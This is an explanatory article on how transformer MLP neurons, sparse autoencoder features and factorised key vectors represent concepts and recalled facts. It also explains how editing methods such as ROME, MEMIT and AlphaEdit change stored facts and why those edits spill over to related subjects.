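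Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a newer method than the one Geva and colleagues used. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced it. Comparing an output vector directly with the unembedding vectors assumes that later layers leave it unchanged, so the J-lens first applies an estimate of their effect. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. Averaging it over many tokens gives one matrix J per layer, which estimates what later layers typically do to a vector d. The J-lens then compares Jd, instead of d, with the unembedding vectors. In the earlier toy example, d = (1, 0) promoted "part". If later layers typically move the first coordinate into the second, Jd is (0, 1), and the neuron promotes "jail" instead.

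With this lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Part of the contrast with the 72% of neurons that Ye and colleagues couldn't interpret arises because a neuron can fire on any mixture of texts but has only one output vector. Apart from its sign, it can't add different things in different contexts, so its output will look more uniform than its triggers. The 1% also only measures how often neurons mix concepts, so the other 99% of cases aren't necessarily easy to read. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the lens itself has errors because some tokens contribute very noisy gradients to the average, and released an improved version.

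Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron by its role, considering both its inputs and its outputs. Triggers that look unrelated count as one mode if the same earlier neurons drive them and the same later neurons use the result. This approach is closest to how the model computes, but it also gives researchers the most freedom to find a description that covers everything.

Testing whether neurons are useful for detection and steering depends less on such judgements. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what their output vectors add, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. These results support the labels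 of the selected neurons, which are a tiny fraction of the total.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Geva and colleagues found that output vectors in lower layers almost never predict the next word. The two results may both be right, because the models differ and because a neuron in a lower layer may add information about the current text, such as its topic, which a next-word test would not detect.

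Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. "Related" is a loose standard, since a neuron for technology companies would be related to thousands of facts. If "Chrome was developed by Google" works the same way, neurons for browsers, software and Google would each contribute to it while also firing for many other facts, and no neuron would be specific to it.

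## Can activation vectors be split into features that span many neurons?

Even if every neuron that helps recall "Chrome was developed by Google" also fires for many other facts, their combination could still be specific to Chrome. A combination of neurons is a direction in the space of key vectors. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to search for such directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

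A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder followed by a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes a strength for each feature, and the ReLU sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's fixed direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. An autoencoder often has 16 to 64 times as many features as x has dimensions. Training minimises

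average over x of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the sum of strengths is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy of x. Some newer versions drop the penalty and instead limit how many features can be active.

The penalty can settle a choice that was open before. The toy key (2, 1, 0) could be written with strengths of 2 and 1 or, using the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with strengths of 1.25 and 1.25. The strengths add up to 3 in the first version and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty is lower with u. But this reason for choosing u comes from the autoencoder's training objective, not from anything the language model does with the key.

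In 2023 Anthropic applied the method to the key vectors of a small language model whose MLP had 512 neurons. It found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the features far more interpretable than the neurons. Artificially activating a feature also changed the model's output in predictable ways. Most later autoencoders work on the residual stream or on value vectors, so their results apply to key vectors only indirectly.

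A transcoder has the same two steps as an autoencoder, but instead of reproducing its input, it takes the MLP's input h and predicts the MLP's output v. It minimises ‖v − W_dec z − b_dec‖² plus a sparsity penalty, with z computed from h. It never uses k, so it serves as a substitute for the MLP rather than decomposing the key vector. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) proposes analysing the trained weights instead. It treats each weight matrix as approximately the product of two larger matrices, one that unpacks mixed activations into separate features and one that computes new features and compresses them again.

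### Factoring the key vectors directly

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, split key vectors without training a second network. They collect the keys of n tokens as the columns of a matrix A and look for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y

Each column of Z is a feature, a pattern of activation across neurons, and each entry of Y is the strength of one feature at one token. Suppose neuron 1 fires for any day of the week, neuron 2 only for Monday and neuron 3 only for Sunday. The columns of Z could then be (1, 1, 0) for Monday and (1, 0, 1) for Sunday, and a key of (3, 3, 0) would be three times the Monday feature. Because strengths can't be negative, features can be added but not subtracted, which tends to produce recognisable parts. The method is called *semi*-nonnegative matrix factorisation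 because the entries of Z can be negative, as activations in gated MLPs often are.

The algorithm reduces the squared error by alternately solving for Z with Y fixed and rescaling the entries of Y with Z fixed. It keeps only the few largest entries in each column of Z, so each feature involves few neurons. Multiplying a feature by W_down gives the direction it adds to the residual stream.

Shafran and colleagues tested the features on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. To test detection, they had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it most, then write five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones, a modest result given that half would do so by chance. The features did about as well as large public autoencoders trained on value vectors, and better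 than autoencoders trained on the same keys with the same number of features.

To test steering, they amplified or reversed each feature while Llama or Gemma continued the phrase "I think that". Another language model then scored the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The factorised features beat the autoencoders' features at every layer tested and often matched or beat differences of means, which need labelled examples. In later layers, though, each feature's description came from the tokens it promotes, so a feature that makes those tokens more likely will tend to score well, whichever method found it.

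Their most relevant result for splitting keys is that the features for the seven days of the week in GPT-2 Large shared a core group of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Monday raised the score of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the other six. The other days followed nearly the same pattern, although the neurons specific to Thursday also raised "Wednesday" a little. The shared and specific parts both have a clear meaning, but the researchers found them by comparing features they had already identified as days of the week.

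When Shafran and colleagues factorised the features again with fewer columns, specific days merged into groups such as "weekend". In autoencoders, conversely, one feature in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. The number of features in a vector therefore depends partly on how many the researcher asks for. Shafran and colleagues argue that splitting may reflect how the model builds specific concepts from general ones, and so need not be an artefact of training the autoencoder.

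These experiments used fewer than 500 features per layer. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), semi-nonnegative factorisation is competitive with autoencoders at small scale, but large-scale comparisons remain limited.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) propose a more radical alternative in *From Directions to Regions*, which drops the single list of directions. They divide the residual stream's space into as many as 32,000 regions and describe each activation by its region's centre plus an offset within a ten-dimensional subspace. Nearby regions can together cover a curved feature. For comparison, they also examined autoencoder features and found that about 75% of those active on a text had no obvious connection to it.

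### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

A meaningful feature in the vector for "Paris" should control something specific about Paris. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark to test this for cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test a "continent" feature, they run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" but replace the feature's value with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

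The cause score is the share of answers that change as intended, and the isolation score is the share of other answers that stay the same. The RAVEL score is the average of the two. A replacement with no effect would score about 50%, because its isolation score would be nearly perfect and its cause score almost zero.

In Llama 2 7B, autoencoder features scored only 47% to 49%. Reconstruction error may partly explain these low scores, because the replacement also swaps the original vector for the autoencoder's imperfect copy. The best method was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a subspace by gradient descent until replacing its contents gives the expected answers. It scored 60% on new cities and other subjects, and 66% on new prompts. Each of its features took up about 4% of the residual stream's dimensions, or roughly 160 directions.

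All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, though they separated language from continent. Since the methods had different training objectives, the difficulty probably lies in how the model stores these attributes. The isolation score of the best method's "country" feature also rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so attributes are harder to separate in early layers, where they are still mixed together.

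*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) includes RAVEL's continent, country and language tests in a larger benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores on that benchmark, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) adds a random subspace for comparison. The table gives each method's score at its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B.

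| Part of the residual stream replaced | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62% | 51% | 57% |
| Whole vector | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Selected entries of the vector | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| Subspace found by DAS | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| DAS with an added nonlinearity | 89% | 79% | 79% |

Autoencoder features did no better than a random subspace on language. They did worse than individual entries of the residual stream on all three attributes, which is a poor result because those entries are not natural units of the model. Averaged over layers, the autoencoder scores were within about three points of those of the random subspace in both Llama and Gemma 2.

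The top scores also need caution. Arad and colleagues warn that expressive nonlinear methods might find features that aren't in the model, and they ask for more controls. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), whose *HyperDAS* paper reported the best RAVEL results on Llama 3 8B at the time, raise a similar concern that powerful methods could inject new information into a model. Muratore and Mathis point out that even a linear subspace that passes the test may not be unique. Such a subspace can also change the answer through a pathway unrelated to the attribute.

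### Do the features belong to the model?

An autoencoder can reconstruct vectors well and still split them into the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "is a browser" as (1, 0) and what is particular to Chrome as (0, 1), so the vector for Chrome is (1, 1). An autoencoder with these two directions would give each a strength of 1, and the training penalty would apply to their total, 2. An autoencoder with a single Chrome feature along (0.71, 0.71) would need a strength of only 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, so training favours the single feature because its penalty is smaller. The "browser" feature then fires for Firefox and Safari but not for Chrome.

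Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024. Absorption makes it harder to separate what is specific to a subject from what it shares with others, because the feature labelled "Chrome" would contain part of what all browsers share. *C²R* (2026) adds a consistency constraint to training that reduces both splitting and absorption without worsening RAVEL scores or reconstruction. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce both problems further but reconstruct the activations less accurately.

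Autoencoders also leave some of the vector unexplained. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder with 160 active features accounted for 85% of the variance in the residual stream. The other 15% had no label, so anyone dividing the whole vector into two meaningful parts would have to assign this remainder to one of them without knowing what it represents.

Another reason for doubt is that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random weights, as Paulo and Belrose found in 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, had reported in 2023 that features were largely universal across different models. If two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well, we can't tell from reconstruction alone which one matches the model's own features.

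Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on synthetic vectors whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 active features out of 3,200. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of the three found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per vector, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features.

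This test was difficult because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a dot product with one feature's direction typically picks up interference nearly half as large as the signal. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered, at least when they were equally common. The other designs' failures show that a design can explain most of the variance without finding the features.

### Interpretable features from random networks

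Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so researchers have compared trained autoencoders with random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. This constrained autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a version of RAVEL, while a normal autoencoder scored 0.90 and 0.72.

However, these directions were not fully random. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction still has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can point in any perpendicular direction. Freezing the decoder directions completely lowered the RAVEL score from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, and in one comparison it lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58, so learning the directions helps. But the completely random directions matched the trained ones at classifying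 text from a single feature (0.70 for both at one sparsity level), probably because a few of some 70,000 features will correlate with almost any topic by chance.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on trained and random-weight versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the larger models, feature descriptions predicted activations about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones. When each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, the descriptions did little better than chance.

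A random transformer still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, which makes a feature for that word easy to find and describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, but not random ones, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The ordinary interpretability score does not capture this difference, because "fires on the word 'press'" can be as accurate as a description of an abstract concept.

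Defenders of autoencoders can accept these results without giving up the method. Heap and colleagues note that a random network still performs a simple computation, which an autoencoder may be describing correctly. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, so training clearly affects the results on some data. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, and would count an autoencoder that clearly beat their baselines as stronger evidence of real features.

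### Do models respond differently to these directions?

If a model computes with features in superposition, it has to suppress the interference between them while preserving real signals. It should therefore respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two, regardless of how the features are labeled.

Researchers tested this in 2026 by gradually rotating activations in layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards a chosen direction until the residual stream near the end of the model changed by a set amount. They repeated this for mixtures of two directions and fitted the equation

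aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

Here a and b are the changes along the two directions, each as a fraction of the change that would be enough on its own. If p is 2, a mixture of the two directions works as well as either one alone. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger to have the same effect.

| Directions | Average p |
|---|---|
| Differences of means between contrasting prompts | 2.42 |
| Most active autoencoder features | 2.28 |
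| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The autoencoder average is above 2, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.14 to 2.47. This is better evidence that the features have something to do with the model's computation than a readable description is. But the effect is small, since at p = 2.28 an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 4% larger than a pure one. The autoencoder result also comes from the 33 most active features at one layer of one model, while the result for differences of means held in six model families.

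The researchers had hoped to find new features by searching for directions with the highest p. Early attempts found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high p appears to be necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

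## What do the key and value carry when a model recalls a fact?

Fact-editing methods rely on a simple account of recall, which *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) states. In this account, the key at the subject's last token encodes the subject, and the value encodes the relation and the object (the fact's answer). For "Chrome was developed by Google", the key at the token "rome" would identify Chrome and the value would hold "developed by Google". Researchers have much better evidence for where recall happens than for what these two vectors contain.

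### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the site of recall by damaging a model's input and then repairing one internal vector at a time. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and 1,000 facts that it knew. The method compares three runs for each fact:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its internal vectors. The correct answer gets an average probability of 27.0%.
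2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the average probability falls to 8.5%.
3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The resulting rise in probability measures how much that vector matters.

Meng and colleagues found that restoring the residual stream just before the answer raised the probability of the correct answer, as expected. Unexpectedly, restoring it at the subject's last token also helped, raising the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average at layer 15. To measure the effects of MLPs and attention separately, they had to restore ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs raised it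 by only 1.6.

They also restored the residual stream while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. The middle MLPs must therefore add something the answer depends on.

These results are weaker evidence about individual value vectors. Restoring ten layers of MLP outputs recovered only about a third of the lost probability, so no single value appears to hold the whole fact. The noise also hides the entire subject, so the method can't distinguish recalling a fact from recognising a name. If the middle MLPs only combined "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of the tower, and later layers retrieved its city, restoring the middle MLPs' outputs would still recover probability in the same way.

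The important MLP activity sometimes happens before the last token of a name. It happened at "Windows" when the model recalled the maker of "Windows Media Player", and at "Mitsubishi" when it recalled the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric".

Park and Jo found the same location in two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They also found it in two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, though the effect was weaker and more spread out. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens and can use the text on both sides. These findings do not show whether the traced location is also the best place to edit.

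### Recall in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each. They found three steps in how the models recall a fact to complete a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by".

The model first adds attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues compared this vector with every token's unembedding vector, took the 50 best matches, and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. This share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. For "Chromecast", the top tokens in GPT-J included "device", "HDMI", "Google" and "Android". Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero reduced the share by about 88% in GPT-2 XL, while doing the same to attention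 outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

Next, the relation reaches the prompt's last token. When the researchers stopped that token from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject cut the probability by up to 60%, but in later layers, so the relation arrives before the information about the subject.

Attention then extracts the answer. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the last token had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when tokens were ordered by how well they matched the subject's vector, so attention doesn't simply copy the subject's most prominent attribute.

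The first step supports the idea that MLP outputs at the subject carry facts about it. But the measure counts related words, and a vector that promotes both "Google" and "Android" may not encode who developed the product. Some of the knowledge may also be stored in attention heads. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head linked the subject's tokens to the answer.

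### One value for many questions

When the relation comes after the subject, the value at "rome" is the same for every question about Chrome, so it can't encode only "developed by Google". If it stores facts at all, it has to carry everything that later words might ask about, something like

v ≈ (made by Google) + (is a web browser) + (released in 2008) + …

with other layers adding further attributes. Replacing the value to change the developer could damage the rest. Meng and colleagues guard against this by penalising new values that change how the model continues "Chrome is a".

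The relation can also come before the subject, as in "The company that developed Chrome is", and could then affect both the key and the value. Editing methods nevertheless use one key per subject, averaged over unrelated prefixes, so they rely on any such effect being small.

If the subject's vector contains many attributes, later layers have to select among them. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that this selection works partly by addition. They measured how much each attention head in Pythia 2.8B directly raises or lowers the score of each possible answer, and split that effect by the token the head took information from.

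Some attention heads, called "subject heads", extract the same attributes of a subject whatever the relation. For example, one promotes "basketball" even after the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". "Relation heads" promote many answers of the right kind, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. "Mixed heads" do both. The MLPs at the last token also promote answers of the right kind, but they don't promote the correct one over the others.

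Suppose a model is completing "The Colosseum is in the country of". The subject adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has a score of 4, while "Rome" and "Spain" each have 2. Softmax makes "Italy" e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "Rome" or "Spain", although the subject and the relation each raised another word's score by the same amount.

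This differs from a clean lookup, in which the relation selects one attribute and the model ignores the others. It means that an unwanted change to a value can affect an answer even when the prompt asks about something else. However, Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten dataset and counted only direct effects on the output. Preliminary results also suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

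### The search for readable steps

In "Fact Finding" (2023), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated how the early MLPs turn a name into attributes, using about 1,500 athletes with two-token names who play baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced the relevant part of Pythia 2.8B to five MLP layers, whose input is the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname. This reduced model identified the right sport 86% of the time.

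Suppose a neuron adds a score for the first name to a score for the last name, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The totals for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan then add up to the same number as the totals for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the neuron fires for both basketball players, it must also fire for at least one of the invented names. To separate the players from the invented names, the model needs a nonlinear step that responds to particular combinations of first and last names.

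The researchers tested two explanations. In the simpler one, each relevant neuron detects a combination of names in a single step and adds everything the model knows about that person. Three results contradicted it:

- Cutting the connections between the MLPs hurt performance, so the layers build on each other's results.
- In the neurons that most directly affected the answer, typically only about 23% of the response to the specific combination arose in the neuron itself. Earlier layers had already produced the rest.
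- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.

In the other explanation, early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, and later layers look that code up. Pure scrambling would leave no readable information about the sport in the early layers, but linear probes for the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A partial version of this explanation might still be true but was very hard to test. The researchers thought they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup.

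One neuron in layer 5 was meaningful. It fired more strongly for the baseball player in 89% of random pairs of one baseball player and one other athlete. Fixing it at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It also fired on unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links".

This neuron complicates the assumption that the key encodes the subject and the value encodes its attributes. Its activation, one entry of the key vector in layer 5, tracks an attribute that many athletes share. MLPs before layer 5 have already added information, so a key can contain what the model has recalled as well as the subject's identity. The Michael Jordan result also suggests that different entries of one key help retrieve different facts. This fits Shone and Dunlap's observation that changing a fact usually required changing many neurons for related concepts.

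### From subject to object with one matrix

The attributes may be easier to read than the process that adds them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single linear map could replace everything a model does between the subject's vector s and the final vector o that produces the answer:

o ≈ W s + b

Each relation has its own W and b. If s encoded developers in one set of coordinates and release dates in another, the matrix for "was developed by" could select the first set and map it to company names.

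Hernandez and colleagues obtained W by averaging the model's Jacobian over eight examples of the relation, then scaled it up by a constant because the raw estimate was too small. Any smooth function has a Jacobian, so finding one doesn't show that the model's computation is linear. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) explains that the test is whether the map works on new cases.

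On new subjects in GPT-J, the map gave the same top answer as the full model more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations. Hernandez and colleagues then inverted the maps to change answers. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they added

Δs = W⁻¹(o_guitar − o_trumpet)

to his vector, using an approximate inverse that ignores the directions to which W barely responds. For the relations they examined closely, this worked about as well as inserting the whole vector of a guitarist. Across relations, the success of these changes correlated at 0.84 with how well the map predicted the model's answers. The maps therefore do more than detect correlated information.

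The maps can also recover facts that the model doesn't output. If a prompt gives the capital of England as Oslo twice, GPT-J will usually repeat "Oslo". In nearly 12,000 prompts of this kind, the relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time, compared with 2% for the model itself. This is good evidence that the subject's vector carries attributes whether or not the model uses them.

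But the maps fail for some relations that the model can recall correctly. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, yet no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The relations where the maps did worst tended to have people or companies as answers. These relations have many possible answers, which Hernandez and colleagues suggest may be too hard to encode linearly at one layer.

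A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, listed by Lee and colleagues, suggests another explanation, since it found linear representations only for pairings that are common in text. The two explanations conflict for "Chrome was developed by Google". A linear map is less likely because the answer is a company, but more likely because "Chrome" and "Google" appear together very often. Frequency could also explain why results for famous subjects don't hold for obscure ones, whose facts people may have more reason to edit.

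### Memory or selector?

An MLP can work as a memory. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, construct MLPs that store chosen key–value pairs, though they consider the mechanisms in trained language models still unclear. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose instead that the subject's vector is already a sum of its attributes, and that the MLP only selects the one the relation specifies.

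They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the networks needed at most 128 dimensions to memorise everything if they could learn the subjects' embeddings, but at least 512 if the embeddings stayed random. With learned embeddings, doubling the number of subjects adds a roughly constant number of dimensions. In theory, the number of dimensions needed is proportional to R log N for N subjects and R relations.

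To find out what the MLP had learned, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained network and invented a new set of facts. They changed only the subjects' embeddings, so that linear maps would read out the new answers. The frozen MLP then answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, which it could not have done by memorizing the old facts. Networks with too few dimensions also made the errors expected of a poor selector. In 78% to 84% of their mistakes, they gave an answer that was true of the right subject but belonged to another relation.

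The evidence from pretrained models is weaker because it comes from probes without interventions. On a benchmark built from Wikipedia, linear probes on the subject's vector ranked the correct answer first for 53% to 55% of the facts that three Llama and Qwen models could recall. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%. The probes worked best about three-quarters of the way through each model and much less well on the input embeddings.

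The two accounts may describe different MLPs. The selector in the small networks acts after the model has processed the relation, whereas editing methods change MLPs at the subject. In a pretrained model, some earlier component has to assemble the attributes of a subject whose name spans several tokens, and Geva and colleagues' experiments suggest that the early MLPs do this. These early MLPs could work as a memory even if later MLPs act as a selector. But Chughtai and colleagues found that the MLPs at the last token promote answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one, so if large models have a selector, it may consist mainly of attention heads.

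## How do editing methods change what a key retrieves, and why do edits spill over?

To make a model complete "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple" instead of "Google", the usual editing methods change W_down at the layers identified by causal tracing. The key for "Chrome" stays the same but retrieves a different value. Every other key passes through the same matrix, so the edit can also change what the model outputs about Firefox.

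### The simplest edit

Meng and colleagues start from their view of W_down as a single memory, known as a linear associative memory. Write W for W_down, so that Wk = v for Chrome's current key and value. If v* is the new value, the edit must add a matrix Δ such that

(W + Δ)k = v*

Since Wk = v, this requires Δk = v* − v. Call this difference r, the residual. Many matrices satisfy the equation, and the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

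Δ = r kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying this Δ by k gives r(k·k)/(k·k) = r, as required. For any other key k₂, the same Δ gives

Δk₂ = r (k·k₂)/(k·k)

So the second subject's value moves in the same direction as Chrome's, by an amount that depends on how much the two keys overlap. It stays the same only if the keys are orthogonal.

Suppose the key for Chrome is k = (10, 1, 0) and the key for Firefox is k₂ = (10, 0, 1). Both subjects strongly activate the first neuron, and each weakly activates one neuron that the other does not. Then k·k = 101 and k·k₂ = 100, so Firefox receives 100/101, or about 99%, of the change meant for Chrome.

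A different update avoids this. Any Δ of the form

Δ = r uᵀ / (u·k)

also sends k to v*, and it changes the value for k₂ by r(u·k₂)/(u·k). With u = (0, 1, 0), the edit relies only on Chrome's own neuron and Firefox receives nothing. The price is that the weights change about ten times as much, and a third key such as (10, 2, 0) now receives twice the intended change.

Some spill-over is also necessary, because Chrome's key varies a little with the preceding text and the edit has to apply to every version. A good u therefore overlaps with every key for Chrome and with few other keys.

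### Three safeguards

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), chooses u = C⁻¹k:

Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)·k)

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it measures how large ordinary keys are in each direction. Among all updates that send k to v*, this one changes the values of ordinary keys least, measured by total squared change. C⁻¹ suppresses the directions in which ordinary keys are large and amplifies those in which they are small.

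In the example, suppose the first neuron's squared activation averages 100 over ordinary text, the other two average 0.1, and the three are uncorrelated. Ignoring a constant factor that cancels, C⁻¹k is (0.1, 10, 0). Its dot products with k and k₂ are 11 and 1, so the spill-over falls from 99% to 9%.

Meng and colleagues tested edits on CounterFact, a dataset they built of 21,919 false facts. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer to the old one, and generalisation is the same measure on paraphrases. Specificity is the share of tests on neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is still correct, where the model prefers that answer. For example, Android is a neighbour when an edit changes Chrome's developer, because Google developed both. Single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL had an efficacy of 100% and lowered specificity only from 78.1% to 75.4%, whereas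 ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered specificity to 40.4%.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are their residuals, the update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, as though the layer already held that many associations. Like C in ROME, it suppresses changes along common directions. The K₁K₁ᵀ term accounts for overlaps among the new keys, so that edits in the same batch interfere less. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective. ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts a small error if that disturbs other values less.

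MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). The first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. The method recomputes the keys after each layer because editing one layer changes the inputs of the next. After 10,000 MEMIT edits on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, GPT-J gave 96.7% of the new answers correctly. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it gave only 21.0% correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

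Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace this weighting with a cut-off. They collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are orthogonal directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the collected keys use it. A matrix P projects onto the directions whose eigenvalues are below 0.01, and the update becomes

Δ = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

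P removes any change along directions that existing facts use noticeably. K_p contains the keys of earlier edits, and its term suppresses changes to those edits. The identity matrix I keeps the update small. If the collected keys had no component in the directions that P keeps, their values would not change. In the toy example, a cut-off between 0.1 and 100 removes the first axis and leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the edit does not spill over.

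These safeguards suppress what most keys share, which is not the same as what two particular keys share. If Chrome and Firefox both activate a browser neuron that few other subjects use, C⁻¹ amplifies that neuron and P may keep it. The specificity scores suggest that this matters in practice. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in sequence:

| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
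|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

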